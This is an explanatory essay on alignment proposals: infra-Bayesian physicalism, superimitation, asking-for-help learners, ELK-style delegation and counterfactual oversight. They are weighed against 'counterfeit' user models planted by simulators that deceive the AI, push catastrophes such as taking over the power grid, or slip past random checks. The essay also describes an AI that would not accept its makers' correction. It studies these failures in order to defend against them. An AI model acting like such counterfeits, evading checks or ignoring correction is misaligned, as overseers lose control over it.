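The third weakness is that the AI would not be corrigible, meaning it would not reliably accept correction from its makers. Once it was confident that it had identified Marsh and her utility function, it would defer to her only as far as that function required. If it had made an error, her protests might not stop it. Kosoy thinks corrigibility is still too vague a concept to solve, but that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger.

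### A theory that could not object to suffering

The original theory had a stranger drawback, the monotonicity principle, which meant that an agent could never prefer that a program not run. Since the theory treats a person's life as a program, an agent could want more happy people to exist but could not want fewer miserable people to exist.

The blank screen example shows why this happens. Nothing physical depended on the output, so α could be {0, 1}, which means that the program isn't running. But α could also be {0}, because a smaller set always meets the transform's conditions. So the agent could never rule out that the program was running somehow, perhaps at an undiscovered level of physics. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. If the program is a person in agony, the worst case is that it runs whatever the agent does, so no action looks better than any other.

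An AI that served Marsh on these terms would ignore much of what she cares about. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after the original article, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and reported that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. In 2023 she considered letting the AI ignore the user's negative values, reasoning that it would have little reason to run the unwanted programs anyway, but this is a weak assurance about suffering.

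*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new transform starts from the cases with the largest possible α. With the blank screen, it keeps {0, 1} and drops the smaller sets, so the agent can conclude that the program isn't running and can prefer that it not run.

The change gives up one reasonable property, which is that making a belief more specific should only remove possibilities. If the agent starts with no view about the output behind the blank screen, the new transform implies that the program does not run. If the agent then settles on the output 0, the transform implies that the program does run, which was not a possibility before. Losing this property seems much less serious than indifference to suffering, but whether the new transform is the right one remains open. Ogren proposes looking for a list of properties that only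 one transform satisfies.

### From PreDCA to computational superimitation

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the proposal physicalist superimitation. A superimitator takes another agent's behaviour as input and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively. For each hypothesis, the new version identifies all the agents and then looks for the user. If it finds no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function. The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function inferred under each one.

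The main change is that Superimitation has no classifier. It relies on the agreement conjecture to keep the AI from mistaking a simulator for the user, so it avoids the part of PreDCA that Kosoy could not see how to build but depends more on a theorem she could not yet prove. The makers must also ensure that the room contains no other agent, or the AI might mistake that agent for its user.

In an optional last step, all the possible users bargain, each with their own beliefs and values. Kosoy added it because a simple average across hypotheses would miss deals that benefit everyone. The step might also let a forged user take part in the bargaining. If the conjecture failed and a few counterfeits got through, the AI would have to offer their makers something to reach a deal.

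*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls all this an informal specification of what the AI should aim for, with no algorithm for achieving it. The plan is to formalise a toy version under unrealistic assumptions and then relax those assumptions step by step. The proposal has since been renamed again, to computational superimitation, and the underlying theory is now called formal computational realism.

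Progress since then has mostly been on the foundations. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with the framework, so Ogren's 2025 article is a real advance. Ogren says the largest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory. Such a theory would include regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses by having to learn the truth instead of knowing it from the start. Without such bounds, nobody can show that a physicalist AI would learn enough about Marsh to serve her.

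Newer papers supply pieces of that theory for other kinds of agent. Kosoy has studied a form of learning in which the learner may give several answers at once and needs only one to be correct. A paper with Appel as first author proves regret bounds for decisions whose outcomes follow a set of probability distributions. Neither covers agents that have to locate themselves in the world.

Kosoy hopes that people will eventually build a superintelligent AI on computational superimitation or a descendant of it, but only once the theory is much more developed and researchers have extensively checked its assumptions. A critic had worried that very few people understand those assumptions well enough to question them.

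### A conditional entry in the ledger

The bridge transform provides the missing rule for where code runs, at least as a definition for finite sets of programs and physical states. If the earlier accounting for free code carries over to a physicalist prior, the counterfeits would trail by 110 bits in all three cases. Simulators could no longer recover 10 of those bits by making copies, because identical copies do not count.

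The makers could also add the precursor filter to Marsh's existing formula without changing the rest. Suppose the filter misses one part in 1,024 of the counterfeits' weight and never discards ordinary Earth.

| Defence | Leads if it works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist prior | −110, −110 and −110 | A learning theory for physicalist agents |
| Precursor filter on its own | −40, −20 and 0 | A way to detect agents, and a classifier |
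| Agreement between the AI and Marsh | Not measured in bits, since it protects the user's identity | A proof |

In the worst case, a filter of that quality would still leave the counterfeits with half the weight. To bring their share below 1% in that case, the filter could miss no more than about one part in 100,000, and it would have to achieve this against simulators who know how it works.

None of these parts is ready to use, so the firm entry is 0 bits and the leads stay at −30, −10 and +10.

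## Using the answer when some counterfeits may remain

In the ledger's worst case, the real Marsh has only 0.1% of the weight, so an AI that averaged the hypotheses' answers would do what the counterfeits want. The makers can instead choose a rule for turning hypotheses into actions that tolerates heavily weighted counterfeits, as long as the real person is still on the list.

### Acting where the hypotheses agree

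Suppose three hypotheses fit Marsh's record: the real Marsh and two counterfeits, A and B. The AI faces a series of yes-or-no questions, and Marsh is available to answer them.

| Question | Real Marsh | A | B | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should it publish its own design? | No | No | Yes | Asks Marsh, who says no, and discards B |
| Should it log its actions? | Yes | Yes | Discarded | Logs them without asking |
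| Should it take over the power grid? | No | Yes | Discarded | Asks Marsh, who says no, and discards A |

After two answers, only the real Marsh is left. This doesn't depend on the weights, so it would hold even if A had started with a billion times her weight.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, call this the enumeration algorithm, the simplest example of KWIK learning. A KWIK learner must almost never give a wrong answer, but it may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and each time it learns the right answer. With n hypotheses, this algorithm says "I don't know" at most n − 1 times, because every disagreement that Marsh settles removes at least one hypothesis.

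Refusing to guess can require a very large number of questions. Suppose a rule has the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", and the learner has to find out which of n conditions matter. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner, which must abstain and ask instead of guessing, may have to do so about 2^(n/2) times. For 100 conditions, that is at most 101 mistakes compared with roughly 10^15 questions.

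### When the person is not fully predictable

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so a single answer rarely refutes a hypothesis outright. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, deal with this in an algorithm that imitates a demonstrator, here Marsh. At each step the AI does the following:

1. It ranks its models of Marsh by their weight, given what she has chosen so far.
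2. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks Marsh to choose.

Suppose the real Marsh has 60% of the weight, A has 30% and B has 10%, and α is 0.006. Asked whether to publish the design, the three would say no with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 2%. The lowest probability is 2% for "no" and 10% for "yes", so the AI asks Marsh with the remaining 88% probability. If Marsh says no, the weights become 69%, 31% and 0.3%, and B falls below the threshold. The next time a similar question comes up, the AI says no with probability 80%, says yes with probability 10%, and asks with probability 10%.

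The choice of α decides how safe this is. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that the AI always keeps it is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% in the example. In the ledger's worst case w is about 0.001, so the same assurance needs an α of 0.00001. The price is more questions. If qₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, then

expected value of Σₜ qₜ³ ≤ |𝒜| α^(−3) (24/w + 12).

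Because the bound applies to cubes, the AI may keep asking forever, but less and less often. With two actions and the worst-case figures, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10^19.

In practice, the imitator may ask far less often than the bound allows. Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit in 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50. However, none of the models was deceptive. The theorem also assumes that the true model is on the list, and the makers have to estimate its weight to set α.

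### How many questions counterfeits can force

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2021) presented the result as a way to limit what hostile agents inside hypotheses can do. Christiano replied with a hard case that has N hypotheses, one of them right, and N dangerous decisions, one per day. On one unknown day, every wrong hypothesis recommends the same catastrophe. On each of the other days, a different wrong hypothesis objects to the correct action. The AI sees one hypothesis disagreeing with all the rest every day, so it can't tell the days apart and has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as 1/w, and Christiano thought that w for a full model of a human is probably below 2^(−10^14).

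Cohen expected the early questions to go much faster, since most wrong models fail on ordinary data and a single answer can remove half of them. After that, the cost would depend on how the weight of the treacherous models compares with that of the true one. Kosoy sketched an algorithm for perfectly predictable people that makes this comparison explicit. Let ε be an upper limit on the counterfeits' total weight and δ a lower limit on the real person's. The AI discards every hypothesis lighter than δ. It accepts an answer if the hypotheses in favour outweigh those against by more than ε, or if none are against, and otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly

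log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

The ledger measures the ratio ε/δ, because a lead of b bits means a ratio of 2^b. At −30 or −10 bits, the real Marsh easily outvotes the counterfeits, and they cannot force a question. At +10 bits, there can be at most about 1,000 counterfeits with as much weight as she has, so they can force about 1,000 questions. At +91 bits, which is the lead in the level case if simulators need to compute only Earth, both numbers rise to about 2.5 × 10^27.

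Christiano expected this to be worse when people are not fully predictable, with the number of questions growing as the square of the ratio. That gives about a million questions at +10 bits. The makers also have to set δ without knowing Marsh's weight. If they allow for an error of 20 bits, they have to tolerate a million times as many hypotheses.

Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, and Kosoy conceded that simulators might gain that much by shortening the bridge rule. She suggested a prior that picks the physics by program length but the bridge rule as a large random machine, so that the honest hypothesis gets no extra penalty for a complicated rule. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any flaw left in such a prior.

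Asking for help is harder to avoid when mistakes cannot be repaired. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, both the rate of asking and the shortfall compared with the mentor can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives bounds for classes of limited complexity. One of its measures of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The class of all programs has infinite VC dimension, because for every finite pattern there is a program that produces it. These guarantees might therefore apply to a brain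 model of fixed form, but they do not cover the universal prior.

### What Marsh cannot tell anyone yet

Marsh can say today whether the AI should publish its design, but not what she would conclude after a year of thought. When the hypotheses disagree about that conclusion, the AI can only be cautious. It could score each action by the lowest score that any surviving hypothesis gives it, and act only if something beats doing nothing. Any counterfeit can then block an action by giving it a low score. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0.3 under all the hypotheses. Marsh gives her favourite plan 0.9, but the counterfeits give it 0. She gives another plan 0.4 and they give it 0.8 or more, so the AI carries out that one. Attackers who know the rule can block everything except the plan they like best among those she would barely accept. The rule still protects her from anything she considers worse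 than inaction, provided that the correct hypothesis is among the survivors, but she loses most of what the AI could have done for her.

### Counting only the near future

The free-code idea comes from Kosoy's 2017 comment under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. In the same comment, Kosoy proposed a way to live with the remaining counterfeits. The AI learns a teacher's goals by watching the teacher act, and it gives very little weight to times when the hypotheses disagree about what the teacher will do. A counterfeit can't disagree all the time, because each disagreement the AI observes counts against it. Kosoy expected attackers to postpone the disagreement until long after the observation period, which would leave a stretch of time when all the hypotheses agree.

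Suppose the hypotheses agree about Marsh's next 30 days and disagree about the other 335 days of the year. If the AI gives each disputed day a thousandth of the weight of an agreed one, the first 30 days account for 98.9% of the total. The AI would learn what she wants in that month, which is to stay healthy, keep her savings and notes, and avoid doing anything she can't undo. These are mostly instrumental goals, which she values because they help with whatever she wants later. An AI that served them well would leave her in a good position to pursue her final goals herself.

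This gives up the answer the pointer was built to find, because Marsh's conclusion comes at the end of the year, in the heavily discounted part. The idea also works only if the AI can keep watching her. In the original formula, observation ends with the record, so a counterfeit could diverge from her a minute later and leave no agreed stretch after it. Someone replying to Kosoy compared the proposal to KWIK learning and called it decent if instrumental goals are enough and the makers build up from them in stages.

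### People who will actually exist

Christiano's later proposal, in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, goes further in this direction. This 2021 report from his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about training an AI to say truthfully what it knows, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. It aims only for answers to clear questions that people can understand, which rules out asking the AI how good the distant future will be.

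The appendix builds a goal out of small judgements instead. Marsh looks at the futures the AI is considering and picks the version of herself one day from now that she would most like to put in charge. She only needs to know ordinary things, such as whether that version of her has eaten and is safe. Tomorrow's Marsh picks her own successor the same way, and so on for a very long time. The AI then chooses its action by predicting how much the last successor would like it.

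Christiano gave two main reasons for abandoning the 2012 formula: it was unclear whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about such an abstract definition, and the formula relied on people in circumstances very unlike real life, who might reach bad conclusions. The new version relies on people living in the actual world, with an AI to defend them. The AI has to keep them safe, gain resources and influence that they can use later, and wait for them to decide, without having to work out their final values itself. According to a later discussion, *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, the people themselves should settle when and how AI takes part in their reflection.

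Small errors can add up along the chain. If each day's choice has a 99.9% chance of preserving what matters, the chance of preserving it through a year of choices is about 69%. The report accepts this risk because people who live without AI also leave control of their lives to the person they will be tomorrow.

Manipulation is a harder problem, because a daily check may not reveal it. In the report's example, someone sees a ten-second advertisement and five years later devotes their life to making paperclips. The report proposes comparing many futures that looked equally good beforehand. If the person cares about paperclips in only one of them, the AI should distrust that one. But if people think clearly in only one kind of atmosphere and slowly go mad in all the others, the same comparison would make the AI distrust the future in which they think clearly. The AI therefore also has to prefer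 conditions like those in which humans developed. The report leaves open how to ask an AI about so many things that might have happened.

Wei Dai doubted that the AI could make the necessary predictions. A long chain of delegation may lead to someone in a future that the AI considers very unlikely, whereas gaining power only requires predicting likely futures. Dai also asked how the last delegate, busy with their own life, would end up judging what people should do today. Copying that person into a virtual room and explaining the situation would bring back the invented setting that Christiano wanted to avoid.

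Christiano answered that the delegates should be almost indistinguishable from people who will really exist, and each should only have to say what they want for their own future. If the AI could not deliver that, it would consider a different course from the start. But he conceded that a delegate might realise something went wrong in their past and keep quiet, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a future in which they don't exist. He considered this a serious gap and did not know how to handle it.

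For Marsh, this design would remove the search through the universal prior for the source of her scan and file, so there would be no formal pointer for simulators to capture. The makers would instead have to rely on the AI's ordinary predictions, which Matolcsi's oracle shows can also be attacked. The report recommends training several systems to report on the AI's knowledge and heeding any one that reports tampering. It warns that this stops working if one of them has been selected for raising alarms, which is how a counterfeit with a veto would behave.

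### Holding the year of thought for real

The makers could restore some feedback by sometimes letting the year take place. Christiano described the general method in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The AI first commits to a prediction, then a random draw decides whether a human will supply the true answer. If the AI can't foresee the draw, it can't behave well only in the cases that people check.

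The AI would predict Marsh's conclusion, and with probability p she would then spend a year in a sealed room. If her answer differed from the prediction, the hypotheses behind the prediction would lose their weight before the AI acted. If she were not selected, the AI would use the prediction. A dominant counterfeit that lies once therefore succeeds with probability 1 − p. The random check is worth −log₂(1 − p) bits to the makers and takes an average of 365p days of Marsh's time.

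| Chance of a real year | Chance that the lie succeeds | Equivalent gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 bits | 4 days |
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 bits | 37 days |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 183 days |
| 99% | 1% | 6.6 bits | 361 days |

A small probability of checking is almost useless here, because one false answer is enough to ruin Marsh's formula. Random checks work well when an AI makes thousands of decisions and a few bad ones are tolerable. If the makers can accept a 99% chance of waiting a year, they may as well wait and ask her.

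Checks are more likely to catch a counterfeit in QACI, because the makers can check each of its fifty or so weeks separately. They could choose a week at random, give the real Marsh the predicted notes from earlier weeks, and let her live through the chosen week. If a counterfeit has to falsify all fifty weeks and the makers check each with probability 10%, it goes undetected 0.5% of the time, a gain of 7.6 bits for an average of five weeks' work. But a counterfeit that falsifies only the last week goes undetected 90% of the time. The makers could always have the real Marsh live through the last week. The counterfeit's author would then have to persuade her through forged notes, which is much harder, though a superintelligent author might manage it.

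Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) lists dangers that random checks do not remove. Simulators can still change the answer on their simulated Earth, and the AI may predict the changed answer. A hostile agent on the real Earth might also gain control of the AI's training data. This would be a new weakness for Marsh, because an enemy can threaten or deceive a woman who is really sitting in a room for a year.

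If the universe is deterministic, simulators who compute our history exactly know the result of the draw in advance, and they can tell the truth whenever the makers are going to check. Basing the draw on quantum noise generated after the AI has committed itself would prevent this, if the noise is truly undetermined. The makers would also have to change the formula to accept new data after the launch, which it currently does not.

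Combining real deliberation with the asking rule would use Marsh's time better than random checks, since she would have to think only when the leading hypotheses disagreed. But with a lead of +10 bits, the counterfeits could force about 1,000 sessions. These would take about 20 years if each lasted a week, and more than her lifetime if each lasted a year. The AI would also have to wait until each session ended.

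None of this adds bits to the ledger, because the dangerous counterfeits differ from Marsh only about the year. The leads stay at −30, −10 and +10 bits.
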